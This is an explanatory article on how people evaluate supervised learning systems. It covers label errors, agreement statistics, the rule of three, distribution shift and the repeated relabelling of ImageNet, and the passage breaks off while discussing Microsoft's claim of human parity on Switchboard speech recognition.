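# Human evaluation of supervised learning systems and the limits of narrow, curated tasks

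## How supervised systems are trained and how people check their outputs

Supervised learning is a method of building a computer system from examples. People collect inputs, such as photographs, and label each one with the output they want, such as the name of the animal in the picture. A training program then adjusts the system until its outputs closely match the labels. People hope the system will also give the right output for inputs that nobody has labelled. They have used this method to build spam filters, speech recognisers and programs that analyse medical scans.

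After a system is trained, people usually supply the standard for testing it. They either write down the right answers in advance and have a program count the matches, or judge the system's outputs one by one. Both methods are easiest when people choose the inputs beforehand and the system has only a few possible answers. It is hard to know how well a good score under those conditions predicts performance on inputs that nobody selected, or on tasks with too many possible answers for a short list.

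*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) traces the rise of scoring systems on examples kept back from training to the late 1980s. DARPA, the American defence research agency, had spent years funding machine vision and translation research that promised a lot, and it wanted to know whether anyone had made progress. It began to favour narrow, well-specified problems with public training data, and it tested entrants on data they had not seen. Bill Highleyman had already outlined many of the same principles in a 1959 thesis on handwritten characters, and he shared his dataset with other researchers by post.

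### From photographs to a score

The staff of a hypothetical nature reserve want a system that sorts photographs from cameras along its paths into deer, fox, bird and empty. They gather 20,000 photographs from one summer and remove duplicates, pictures of hikers and anything too dark or blurred to identify, which leaves 12,000. These are curated inputs, meaning inputs that people selected, cleaned or filtered before using them to train or test the system. The filtering is sensible, since a photograph that nobody can identify is of little use as an example, but the cameras will still take dark and blurred pictures once the system is in use.

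Raters then label the photographs. A rater is anyone who labels an input or judges an output, whether a paid crowd worker or an expert. *On Truthing Issues in Supervised Classification* lists common reasons for raters' mistakes, including fatigue and differences in expertise, attention and motivation. If two raters give one photograph different labels, at least one of them is wrong, and both may be wrong even when they agree. The reserve could have two people label every photograph and a senior ecologist settle the disagreements, a step known as adjudication. The result is the reference label, a human judgment that the staff will treat as the correct answer when they score the system. Empirical studies suggest that roughly 5% of labels in real datasets are wrong, according to *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026).

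Before training starts, the staff set aside 2,000 of the labelled photographs as a test set, to be used only for scoring. For each of the other 10,000, the training program feeds the photograph to the system, compares the output with the label, and slightly adjusts the numbers inside the system to make the labelled answer more probable. It goes through all 10,000 several times. A large enough system can memorise its training photographs, including any labelling mistakes, so a high score on them is weak evidence that it can label new ones. The staff therefore judge the system by the share of test photographs for which its output matches the label.

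*How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (Khan and Misri, 2026) reports results for Laya, a model that reads a message and a question with named options (such as which department should handle a ticket) and returns a probability for each option. Before any training on the task, Laya answered 69.4% of 1,065 held-out items correctly. With 143 labelled examples it reached 74.3%, and with all 2,818 it reached 86.9%. No person labelled any of the data. A language model wrote each message to fit an intended answer, and a second pass, which did not see that answer, picked an option for itself. The researchers kept a message only if the two answers matched. This is double labelling without people, and like the human version, it misses any mistake that both passes make.

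### Labelling blind and judging the output

A person can check the reserve's system in two ways. In blind labelling, the rater labels the photograph without seeing the system's answer, and a program then compares the label with the answer. In output review, the rater sees both the photograph and the system's answer and says whether the answer is right.

With blind labelling, the system cannot sway the rater. The staff can also reuse the labels to score any number of later systems without asking anyone to look at the 2,000 test photographs again. The weakness is that the scores don't reveal mistakes the raters have in common. If the raters all tend to miss a small bird sitting still among leaves and label the picture "empty", the same error appears in both the training labels and the test labels, so the system learns it and its wrong answers are scored as correct. Blind labelling is also rigid.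 If a photograph contains both a deer and a bird but is labelled "deer", the system's answer of "bird" counts as an error, though nobody looking at the picture would object.

Output review works well for the deer and the bird, because the reviewer can accept any defensible answer. It works less well for the bird in the leaves. A reviewer who sees a photograph of foliage labelled "empty" has little reason to search it, and people tend to accept a machine's output even when their own judgment or the evidence contradicts it, which researchers call automation bias. Which errors the reviewer finds also depends on which outputs they see. If the staff open only the "fox" folder, they will find every deer misfiled there but miss any fox that the system filed under "empty".

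People who check a system's outputs can be less accurate than the system itself. Cormack and Kołcz reported this for email in *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth*. Labels from user feedback and labels from third-party adjudicators both contained more errors than the best filters made, even when those filters were trained on labels from the same source.

### Sensitivity, specificity and kappa

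A single percentage does not show which mistakes the system makes. If the reserve's staff care mainly about foxes, they can treat each output as either "fox" or "not fox" and ask for two numbers. Sensitivity is the share of photographs with a fox that the system marks "fox". Specificity is the share of photographs without a fox that it marks "not fox". *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* adds the positive predictive value, which is the share of "fox" answers that are correct. It notes that sensitivity and specificity are generally taken to be stable for a given test, while the predictive value changes with how common the thing being tested for is.

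The movement can be very large. Let the system have a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, and let the staff test it on a balanced set of 500 fox photographs and 500 others. It marks 450 of the foxes correctly and 25 of the others wrongly, so about 95% of its "fox" answers are right. Now run it on 10,000 photographs straight from the cameras, of which 100 contain a fox. It finds 90 of those and wrongly marks 495 of the remaining 9,900. About 15% of its "fox" answers are right. The system has not changed at all; the staff put far more foxes into the test set than there are on the paths. (A system that never answered "fox" would be right on 99% of the same 10,000 photographs, which is why overall accuracy is a poor guide to rare things.)

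Rare things also distort the measurement of how well raters agree. Say two raters each go through 100 photographs, each marks 90 of them "not fox", and they give the same answer on 86. That sounds respectable. But two people who marked 90% of photographs "not fox" at random would both say "not fox" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of them and both say "fox" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they would agree on 82% without looking at a single picture. The statistic kappa measures how much of the possible agreement above chance the raters achieved:

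kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.22

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. A kappa of 0.22 is fair here because the raters rarely agree on which photographs show a fox. Each rater marked 10 photographs "fox", but they agreed on only 3 of them. Their other 83 agreements were that a photograph had no fox. If both raters had used the two answers equally often, chance agreement would be 0.5, and the same 86% agreement would give a kappa of 0.72. Kappa measures only agreement, so two raters who both overlook the bird in the leaves still count as agreeing.

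### Scoring against labels that are sometimes wrong

Since reference labels contain mistakes, a score is a measure of agreement with the raters, and it is possible to work out how far that departs from the truth. Call the system's true accuracy *a* and the accuracy of the reference labels *r*, and take a two-way choice. The system gets a point in two situations. Either it and the label are both right, or both are wrong, because with only two answers available two wrong answers must be the same answer. If the system's mistakes have nothing to do with the raters' mistakes, the probabilities multiply:

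score = *ar* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *r*)

With labels that are 95% right, a perfect system scores 0.95, and a system with a true accuracy of 0.97 scores 0.97 × 0.95 + 0.03 × 0.05 = 0.923. Both scores are below the systems' true accuracies, but the better system still scores higher, and anyone who knows the label accuracy *r* can solve the formula for the true accuracy *a*.

Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels*, proved a more general version for any number of categories. They assume that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true category, not on the photograph, and that the right label is still the most common one within each category. Under these assumptions, the classifier with the highest expected score against the faulty labels is the perfect one, and its expected score is 1 minus the labels' error rate.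 Their result also implies that, with 1,000 labelled test items, there is at least a 99% chance that the measured score overstates the long-run score against such labels by no more than 0.048.

So faulty labels need not ruin a comparison, and using them can even save money. Lam and Stork (2003), in *Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels*, asked how many cheaply labelled test items are worth one perfectly labelled item, and found that the number can be surprisingly low for realistic error rates. For the system above, with a true accuracy of 0.97 and labels that are 95% right, the usual variance formula gives about three cheaply labelled items. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, goes further and argues that if the purpose is only to rank systems and the annotators are unreliable, collecting just one label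 per item is best.

All of this assumes that the system's errors are independent of the errors in the labels, which is the assumption most likely to fail. Lam and Stork stated this assumption and also derived bounds for when it fails. The raters who labelled the test set usually labelled the training set too, or worked from the same instructions, and a system trained on their labels picks up their habits. *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data* (2011) points out that if one mechanism labelled all the data, the same systematic errors run through all of it, and high accuracy on the test set may only mean that the method has fitted those errors very well. Four imaginary systems, all scored against labels that are 95% right, show how badly the ranking can go wrong.

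| System | True accuracy | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Wrong on 3%, unrelated to the raters' mistakes | 0.97 | 0.923 |
| Repeats every rater mistake and is wrong on another 2% | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Repeats every rater mistake and makes no others | 0.95 | 1.00 |

The least accurate of the four systems scores three points higher than the perfect one. An estimate of *r* can help people spot this, because no system can be expected to score above *r* if its errors are independent of the raters' errors. A score of 0.98 against labels that are 95% right is therefore a sign, sampling luck aside, that the system shares the raters' mistakes. The system differs from the labels on 2% of items and the labels differ from the truth on 5%, so the system must be wrong on at least 3% and at most 7%.

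An experiment by Khan and Misri shows how much the kind of labeling mistake matters. They deliberately corrupted some of Laya's training labels and left the test labels alone. Replacing 10% of the training labels with a random wrong option made no detectable difference, and replacing 20% lowered accuracy by 3.4 points. Accuracy fell by 7.4 points when they replaced 20% with the wrong option that the model already tended to confuse with the right one. These are single runs, and the researchers say their method of choosing the wrong options may exaggerate the gap. The damage was visible only because the test labels were free of the added errors. If the test set had contained the same swaps, a model would have scored better by learning them.

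Their data also suggest that real leftover errors may be of the harmful, clustered sort. A labelling model from a different family disagreed with the reference labels on 3.5% of the test items, and in about half of its disagreements on the multiple-choice questions (16 of 33) it chose that easily confused option. Disagreement does not prove that the reference label was wrong, but it does show where an adjudicator should look first.

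### Ruling out rare mistakes

Suppose the reserve wants to be sure that the system almost never labels a fox "empty", and reviewers find no errors in a random sample of its outputs. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance that *n* random checks all find no errors is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for a small *p* gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. This result, known as the rule of three, means that if *n* random checks find no errors, the staff can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/*n*.

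Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom were claiming zero deaths or zero complications in their operations. They credit the formula to Hanley and apply it for *n* above 30. For the reserve, a perfect result on all 2,000 test photographs would only rule out error rates above about 1 in 670. To rule out an error rate of 1 in 10,000, the reviewers would need about 30,000 checks without a mistake. A system with that error rate has a 37% chance of getting through 10,000 checks without a mistake.

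The same limit applies separately to every group of inputs that matters. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug-safety specialists use the rule this way for patients of different ages and sexes. If only 300 of the reserve's 30,000 checked photographs were taken at dusk, the staff can say only that the error rate at dusk is below about 1%.

The rule also assumes that reviewers make no mistakes. If they notice only half of the errors, the staff need 60,000 clean checks for the same assurance. Blind labels that are 95% right are no use here, because they would disagree with even a perfect system on about 1,500 of 30,000 photographs, and someone would have to settle each disagreement before the staff could call the sample clean.

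### Which inputs a test score covers

According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, a test score applies beyond the test photographs only if three conditions hold. The test data must be independent of the systems being tested. Each test item must be drawn independently at random from the distribution of inputs that the score is meant to describe. There must also be enough items for the average to stabilize.

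The reserve's staff could break the independence condition without noticing. If they try forty versions of the system and keep the one with the highest test score, part of that score comes from luck on those particular 2,000 photographs. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues observe in *Guilt Free Data Reuse* that standard statistical guarantees assume the analyst fixed the procedure before seeing the data, whereas in practice people adjust parameters after looking at results and reuse the same dataset. Near-duplicates cause a similar problem. If a camera fires ten times at one deer, seven of the frames may end up in the training set and three in the test set, and the test then partly measures memory. Khan and Misri removed test texts that appeared word for word in the training pool, but did not search for near-duplicates.

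The condition about random draws fails in a more ordinary way when the inputs change over time. Winter comes, the reserve buys a different make of camera, and the system starts receiving dark and blurred pictures like those the staff threw out in the first week. Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs on which people trained and tested a system and those it receives in use. The system may do nearly as well on winter photographs as it did on the summer test, or much worse, and the staff cannot tell which from the 2,000 test results. A machine-learning lecture from the University of British Columbia uses an extreme case to show that some assumption is unavoidable. If an adversary flipped every label in the training data, success in training would be no evidence of success in the test.

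*The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, states that accuracy figures do not carry over from one dataset to another, even when the datasets are similar, and that model rankings are the more useful result of benchmark tests. Rankings help a researcher who is choosing between two methods. They help the reserve less, because its staff need to know how many foxes they are missing. To find out, they would have to draw a fresh, unfiltered random sample from the winter stream and pay raters to label it.

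### What a short list of answers hides

A system's decision range is the set of outputs it can choose from. The reserve's system has a narrow range of four possible answers. Laya's range is also narrow, with at most twelve options per question in these tests.

Outputs are quick to check when their range is narrow. At ten seconds a photograph, one person could do the 30,000 checks in about 83 hours. Because raters must choose among the same four words, a program can compare their answers, and the staff can compute agreement, sensitivity and the other measures without reading anything. They can also combine thousands of judgments from people with modest training, because each judgment requires little skill.

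A one-word answer shows almost nothing about how the system arrived at it. One system may output "fox" because of the muzzle and the tail, and another because the picture shows the bank beside camera 7, where a vixen has her den and nearly every photograph has a fox in it. The bank is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the curated data but not in general. People could tell the two systems apart by moving camera 7, but not by checking 30,000 answers on photographs from the same cameras in the same season, because both systems can give the same answer for every one.

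A fixed list of answers also limits what can count as a mistake. If a badger walks past, the system still has to answer deer, fox, bird or empty. A blind rater with the same four options has to do the same, and if both choose "fox", the score goes up. Designers can add a "none of these" option or let the system decline to answer; Laya has a separate component that estimates whether the model should act at all. Designers can also let the system write a caption, which can mention the badger. If the caption happens to mention the bank, a reviewer can also see that the system took the bank as evidence of a fox. But two good captions of the same photograph may share hardly any words, so matching against a stored label no longer works, and somebody has to check every part of each caption against the picture.

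## ImageNet: photographs with one label each

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs used to test object-recognition programs. The standard version dates from 2012 and has 1,000 classes, including computer mouse and Saharan horned viper. Each test photograph has one stored label, and only a system's first answer counts. AlexNet, the first landmark result on ImageNet, scores 56%, and the best supervised models now score about 91%. The official test labels are secret, so researchers use another 50,000 photographs, 50 for each class, as the test set. Several groups have rechecked those 50,000 labels by hand, and their work helps show how far a single reference label can be trusted.

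### How the photographs got their labels

The makers of ImageNet took their class names from WordNet, a lexical database of English. They searched the internet for pictures of each class, then showed the results to crowd workers and asked whether the named object was present (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020, *Are we done with ImageNet?*). The workers therefore did not have to choose among 1,000 names. A picture's selection frequency for a name is the share of workers who say the picture shows the named object (Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues, 2024, *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*). If eight workers out of ten say that a photograph shows a hammer, its selection frequency as a hammer is 0.8.

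The workers answered a yes-or-no question, while the systems later scored against their answers had 1,000 options. Much of the trouble with the labels comes from that difference. A worker who sees a feather boa and is asked whether it is a quill may well say yes, because nobody has offered "feather boa" as an alternative. Beyer and colleagues found this error, along with a school bus labelled "passenger car". A photograph of a desk with a monitor, a keyboard and a mouse on it gets whichever of those names somebody had typed into the search engine. Some separate classes also have names that mean the same thing, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses", or "laptop" and "notebook".

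Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, found that 797 of the 50,000 test photographs also appear, pixel for pixel, in the training set, each with a different label. The makers had apparently removed duplicates within each class but not across classes. Of the conflicting training labels the researchers could check, about two thirds were also defensible.

### Rechecks from 2020 to 2022

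Beyer and colleagues, at Google and DeepMind, let raters consider alternatives to the original label. They gathered candidate labels for each photograph from six image-recognition models and added the original label. Where all the models agreed with the original, the researchers kept it without asking raters. For each of the other 24,889 photographs, five crowd workers saw up to eight candidates at a time and answered yes, no or maybe to each. The researchers then weighted the answers by each worker's estimated error rate. A photograph could end up with several labels, and the researchers dropped the 3,163 photographs that ended up with none.

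The original labels were right 90.0% of the time when judged by the new ones. Two models, Noisy Student and BiT-L, scored about 90.5%, so they predicted the workers' judgments slightly better than ImageNet's own labels did. Gains on the original labels had also become a weaker sign of gains on the new ones. An extra percentage point on the original labels went with 0.86 of a point on the new ones among the weaker half of the models, but only 0.51 among the stronger half.

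The researchers then showed raters the models' supposed mistakes, together with the labels that counted as correct and example pictures of the classes, and asked whether each one was really a mistake. Raters judged that a significant fraction were not, and this happened far more often with errors counted under the old labels than with those counted under the new ones. They could not decide some cases, typically those involving closely related classes that only a specialist can tell apart.

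Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, examined ten widely used test sets of images, text and sound, including ImageNet. An algorithm flagged the labels that were least plausible given a trained model's predictions. Five workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, then checked each flagged label (or a sample, for the two largest sets). The researchers counted an error if fewer than three of the five agreed with the stored label. They estimated that on average at least 3.3% of labels were wrong, from 0.15% in a set of handwritten digits to about 10% in a set of quick sketches. The estimate for ImageNet was 5.8%.

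That estimate was a lower bound, because nobody had checked the labels that the algorithm did not flag. Experts therefore checked 1,000 of those labels in ImageNet. They spent 67 seconds on each photograph, compared with five for crowd workers, and found a problem with 16%. This raised the estimate for ImageNet to nearly 20%. But the higher figure includes many photographs whose label was not really wrong. In 9.1% of the photographs the experts checked, the stored label and another label both applied.

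By 2022 the best models made few enough mistakes for people to review every one. Vasudevan and colleagues tested a model called ViT-3B on about 20,000 photographs for which earlier experts had judged which labels were acceptable. Roughly a fifth of the photographs had more than one acceptable label. The model still made 676 apparent mistakes. A panel of five researchers reviewed these, looking up definitions and arguing out their disagreements. They accepted "taxi" for a plain yellow car, for example, after recognising a bridge in the background and looking up what that city's taxis look like. They struck out 298 of the mistakes because the prediction was right or unclear, or because the reference label was faulty. They rated about 40% of the remaining 378 as major, meaning that a person who knew the class definitions would find them obviously wrong.

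The same researchers compared models with people on 1,000 photographs. The best human labeller from an earlier study scored 97.4% and ViT-3B scored 97.8%. Such results lead to claims of human parity, meaning that a system scores as well as people on a given test. Here the claim depends on the mix of classes. The human was ahead on objects, 99.0% to 98.1%, but behind on animals and other organisms, 95.4% to 97.4%. This second group includes breeds of dog, which make up about 120 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

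These rechecks mostly examined photographs where a model disagreed with the label, so they could miss wrong labels that the models repeated. Beyer and colleagues kept about 25,000 labels without human review because the models agreed with them. A panel that reviews only a model's apparent mistakes can only raise its score. Northcutt and colleagues' expert sample was the exception, and it roughly tripled their estimate of label errors.

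### Labelling all 50,000 photographs again

Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled ImageNet photographs from scratch. They trained seven annotators at the Czech Technical University in Prague, none of whom was an expert in telling species apart. Each annotator worked on a group of related classes, about ten on average. Because the class names were often misleading, the annotator first looked through the photographs in each class and wrote a definition based on what they showed. The class "tiger cat", for example, contains striped house cats, small wild cats called oncillas, and tigers. The annotator then drew a box around each object and named it.

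The researchers had expected to write the guidelines once, but annotators kept raising questions, such as whether a toy gun is a gun, and the answers changed the rules partway through. At first the rule was to label every visible object, so the labels depended on how far each annotator zoomed in. Zooming in on one photograph of a fountain revealed a sock. The later rule covered only objects that stand out when a person first looks at the picture.

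Volkov and colleagues found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong. About 4,150 of the mislabelled photographs showed a different ImageNet object from the one named, and the other 1,886 (3.8% of all the photographs) showed nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. They also found that 33.3% of the photographs showed objects from more than one class, while earlier relabellings had put the share with several valid labels at between 11.0% and 21.6%. Volkov and colleagues attribute their higher figure to the original rule about labelling everything, so the figure partly depends on the instructions.

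They rescored current systems on the 48,114 photographs with at least one valid label. Some of these systems are multimodal language models, chatbot-style models that take pictures as well as text.

| System | How it learned | Old labels | New labels | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | Supervised on ImageNet | 91.3% | 91.4% | +0.05 |
| EfficientNetV2 | Supervised on ImageNet | 87.1% | 88.2% | +1.2 |
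| SigLIP2-g | Matching images to text | 86.7% | 89.0% | +2.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | Multimodal language model | 72.5% | 77.6% | +5.1 |
| Gemma 4 | Multimodal language model | 69.5% | 74.9% | +5.4 |
| Qwen3-VL | Multimodal language model | 71.0% | 77.0% | +6.1 |

EVA-02's score hardly changed under the new scoring, even though accepting any valid label is more lenient and would be expected to raise every score.

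The language models' totals are low partly because of the answer format. The models answer in free text, and a program matches each answer to the nearest class name. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) showed that GPT-4o's score on the same 625 photographs depends on the options it is given. With four options, three of them random, it picked the original label 99.6% of the time. It scored 90.7% when the wrong options were easy to confuse with that label, and 74.7% when the options were all 1,000 class names.

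Even careful relabellings differ on which labels are wrong. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, compared the 2026 labels with the 2020 labels of Beyer and colleagues. The two sets agree on whether the original label is right for 86% of photographs. The original label is wrong for 11.1% of photographs according to the 2026 labels, by Guo's count, which leaves out the unsure cases, and for 15.7% according to the 2020 labels. At those rates the two sets would agree on about 77% by chance, so kappa is only about 0.4. Roughly 6% of the original labels are wrong according to both sets, and about 20% are wrong according to at least one.

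### Whether supervised models learned the raters' habits

ImageNet's training and test labels came from the same search-and-confirm procedure, so some of a supervised model's test accuracy may come from reproducing that procedure's quirks.

Beyer and colleagues tested whether models exploit biases in ImageNet's labelling, using photographs that have several valid labels. Nearly all pictures of a desktop computer also show a monitor, and most show a keyboard and a desk. A model that named one of the valid objects at random would match the stored label "desktop computer" about 30% of the time. The model Noisy Student matched it 71% of the time. They concluded that a significant fraction of recent progress came from exploiting these biases. However, a model that always named the most prominent object would also beat random choice if people who search for "desktop computer" tend to find pictures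 with the computer in the middle.

Northcutt and colleagues ranked 34 models on the 1,428 ImageNet photographs for which workers had agreed on a different label. NASNet, a large model, came first under the original labels and 29th under the corrected ones. ResNet-18, a small model, went from last to first. Removing the errors from the full test set left the rankings unchanged. The selection method may explain part of the reversal on these photographs. The algorithm's suggestions came from ResNet-50, and a photograph was included only if workers accepted ResNet-50's answer. This favors similar models, such as ResNet-18.

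Kisel and colleagues, who worked on 625 of the classes before the full reannotation was finished, provide figures that allow a more direct check. For each model, they give the share of photographs it gets right under the old labels and the share it gets right under both the old and new labels. The difference is the share for which the model gave an old label that the annotators had rejected. The models divide as follows on the 2,972 photographs that had a rejected label and some other valid one.

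| System | Gave the rejected old label | Gave a valid new label |
|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | 61% | 28% |
| EfficientNet-L2 | 58% | 29% |
| SigLIP 2 giant | 48% | 34% |
| GPT-4o | 38% | 38% |
| Qwen3-VL | 30% | 39% |

None of these photographs was meant to be in the training data, so EVA-02 must have predicted the wrong labels from patterns it had learned elsewhere. Some of these predictions are ordinary mistakes. A wrong label is often close to the right one, such as "weasel" for a mink, and a model can confuse the two for the same reason a person does. GPT-4o gives the rejected label 38% of the time, and the gap between 38% and 61% is probably a better measure of learned habit than 61% alone. The annotators had also rejected some labels by mistake.

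A small set of expert labels supports the same conclusion. A specialist relabelled photographs from four classes of the weasel family and found that nearly every photograph labelled "black-footed ferret" showed a domestic ferret. On 159 of these photographs, EVA-02 scored 74% and GPT-4o scored 64% under the original labels. Under the expert's labels, EVA-02 scored 81% and GPT-4o scored 84%. With so few photographs, GPT-4o's final lead could easily be luck, but its score rose by 20 points while EVA-02's rose by 7.

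Supervised models seem to have learned the raters' habits and gained part of their lead over other systems that way, but EVA-02 is still 14 points ahead of GPT-5.4 under the 2026 labels.

### When annotators can see a model's answer

Volkov and colleagues' annotators used software that showed, beside each photograph, boxes proposed by one model and the 20 labels that another model, OpenCLIP, rated most likely. These suggestions reminded them of options that the original workers never saw and helped them notice objects they might have missed.

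Kisel and colleagues studied how annotators respond when a model contradicts them. They asked the annotators to re-examine the photographs whose original label the annotators had rejected. The annotators saw four answers in random order, without being told the source of each: the original label, their team's new label, and the predictions of GPT-4o and SigLIP 2. GPT-4o had given a valid class name that conflicted with the team's label on about half of the photographs. In these cases, the annotators adopted GPT-4o's answer, alone or alongside their own label, for 52.6% of photographs with one label and 49.5% of those with several. They kept at least part of their own label and added nothing from GPT-4o for 30.9% and 47.5%, respectively.

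In half of the disputes over single-label photographs, the annotators decided that their first correction had been completely wrong. These cases made up about a quarter of all the single-label photographs on which they had overruled ImageNet.

It is hard to tell how much of this was correction and how much was the predictions influencing the annotators. Hiding the source of each label removes one cause of automation bias, because annotators can't defer to a model if they don't know which answer came from it. But a plausible label can still sway them when the picture is unclear, which is how "quill" came to be accepted for a feather boa with no model involved. Volkov and colleagues themselves list the risk that predictions influence annotators. To measure this effect, researchers would have to slip false labels into the suggestions for photographs with known contents and count how many the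 annotators accept.

Showing annotators model predictions could also distort the scores by steering their choices. In the final round of checking, which was still under way when Volkov and colleagues published, annotators saw predictions from multimodal language models, the kind of system that gained most from the new labels. That round cannot explain the whole gain, because GPT-4o had already gained 6.0 points on the first-pass labels for the 625 classes.

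### The same recipe, with lower scores

Better labels give a more accurate measure of how well systems do on these 50,000 photographs, but don't show whether the scores hold for new ones. To test that, Recht and colleagues (2019) built a replacement test set called ImageNetV2. According to Anzaku and colleagues, Recht's team took photographs with similar upload dates from the same website, Flickr, gave workers the same instructions, and matched the original distribution of selection frequencies. Although the new set was meant to match the old one, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points across the models. The models' relative standing changed much less. According to Beyer and colleagues, Recht's team concluded that gains on the old set carried over fully to the new one.

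Recht and colleagues thought the new photographs were slightly harder. Engstrom and colleagues (2020) suggested that they might be harder because of a statistical bias in how the replication matched selection frequencies. A selection frequency from a handful of workers is a noisy estimate, and the same measured frequency can mean different things in different pools of photographs.

Suppose ten workers look at each photograph in a collection, where 90% of workers would confirm a clear photograph and 50% would confirm a doubtful one. A clear photograph gets exactly eight confirmations 19% of the time, and a doubtful one 4% of the time. In a filtered collection where 90% of the photographs are clear, only about 2% of those with eight confirmations are doubtful. In a fresh pool of search results that is half doubtful, 18% are. Someone who matches the two sets on "eight out of ten" will therefore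 unknowingly include more doubtful photographs in the new set. Anzaku and colleagues report that only 3.6% of the drop in accuracy remained unexplained after Engstrom's team corrected for this bias. Even if that figure is in percentage points of accuracy rather than a share of the drop, the bias would account for at least about two thirds of the drop.

Anzaku and colleagues argue instead that ImageNetV2 has more photographs with several valid labels, so models lose more points for correct answers that don't match the stored label. To test this, they gave each of 315 models as many guesses as a photograph has valid labels, and the accuracy gap between the two sets shrank substantially. But the difference in content looks too small to be the full explanation. They cite an earlier estimate, from 1,000 photographs in each set, that 30.0% of the original and 34.4% of ImageNetV2 have several valid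 labels. If models failed on all the extra photographs, their accuracy would fall by 4.4 points, or about 8.5 at the upper end of the sampling error. The rest would have to come from models doing worse on the multi-label photographs in the new set than on those in the old.

Vasudevan and colleagues' panel also reviewed a sample of 100 errors that ViT-3B made on ImageNetV2. They found that 47 were correct answers or had problematic labels, which is not significantly different from the 44% in the original set. If about half of the errors in both sets are not real errors, then a model that makes more errors on ImageNetV2 is also making more real ones. The sample was small and covered only one model, and the scoring already allowed several labels.

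The selection bias is the best-supported cause, and it is compatible with Recht and colleagues' view because it explains how harder photographs got in despite the matching. Multiple labels probably add a few points to the drop. For anyone who relies on a test score, the size of the effect matters more than its cause. A team that tried to repeat the selection step by step still ended up with photographs on which every system did clearly worse.

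### Objects that nobody framed

Other test sets deliberately use photographs unlike ImageNet's. ObjectNet, which Barbu and colleagues published in 2019, contains what Beyer and colleagues call challenging "real-life" images in diverse contexts. Low scores on it could mean that systems fail on unfamiliar views, but its labels also need checking. Volkov and colleagues looked at photographs on which GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g give the same answer. On comparable ImageNet photographs with corrected labels, the shared answer is wrong 5.3% of the time. On ObjectNet, it conflicts with the stored label 9.0% of the time. Volkov and colleagues attribute the difference, about 436 photographs, to labelling errors. This assumes that shared answers are no more likely to be wrong on ObjectNet than on ImageNet, which is doubtful because ObjectNet was built to be difficult.

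Researchers also make harder tests by keeping the photographs that existing models get wrong, but this method also collects mislabelled photographs. Guo found 1,892 ImageNet photographs that all 66 supervised models in the study got wrong, and 61% of those with a clear annotation had a wrong label. Only 11% were suitable for a hard test, meaning that the photograph was correctly labelled, it showed a single object, and no model named anything in it. In ImageNet-Hard, a published test of this kind, 32% of the photographs taken from ImageNet have no correct label among the accepted answers.

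Volkov and colleagues' boxes allow a different test of unusual views. Besides the subject the photographer aimed at, the boxes mark things that were merely in the frame, such as the wheel of a passing car. The researchers cut out all 96,051 marked objects and had the models classify each one. EVA-02 fell from 91.4% on whole photographs to 58.0% on the cut-outs. Gemma 4 fell from 75.4% to 59.7%, slightly above EVA-02, and SigLIP2-g did best with 71.4%. Many of the cut-outs are small and lack the surroundings that would help a person too. With wider crops that still contained only one marked object, EVA-02 recovered to 77.8%, still about 14 points below its score on whole photographs, and Gemma 4 recovered to 65.8%.

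## Speech and translation: systems scored against human work

Speech recognisers have to write down every word in a recording and translation systems have to produce a whole text in another language, whereas a system tested on ImageNet picks one name for each photograph from a short list. Researchers often compare both kinds of system with professional transcribers and translators, and some of the best-known claims of human parity come from these two fields. Transcribers mostly agree about what a speaker said, so a program can score a transcript by comparing it with a human one. Two good translations of the same paragraph may share few words, so people usually have to read translations to score them.

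### Word error rate

To score a transcript, a program lines it up with a reference transcript written by a person, so that the two differ as little as possible. It then counts substitutions (a wrong word), deletions (a missing word) and insertions (an extra word):

word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words in the reference

Suppose a speaker says "I think we should leave at nine" and the system writes "I think we leave at a night". The system has dropped "should", added "a" and replaced "nine" with "night". That is three errors against seven reference words, an error rate of 43%. The rate can exceed 100% because there is no limit on how many words a system can add. Every word also counts the same, so dropping "not" raises the rate no more than dropping "the".

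### Microsoft and IBM on the Switchboard calls

Switchboard is a collection of American telephone calls in which strangers discuss an assigned topic. *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (2015) gives the error rates of successive systems on such calls: 43% in 1995, 19.3% in 2000, 15.2% in 2004 and 8.0% in 2015. It puts the human error rate at about 4%. In *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016) could trace the 4% figure only to a "personal communication", so they measured human error themselves.

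Microsoft already paid a firm to transcribe recordings every week. One transcriber wrote each transcript from scratch, and a second listened again and corrected it. One week, Microsoft's researchers added the test recordings to the batch without comment. The test had a Switchboard part and a harder part called CallHome, in which friends and relatives talk about whatever they like. Microsoft's system made slightly fewer errors than the professionals on both parts, and the researchers claimed human parity.

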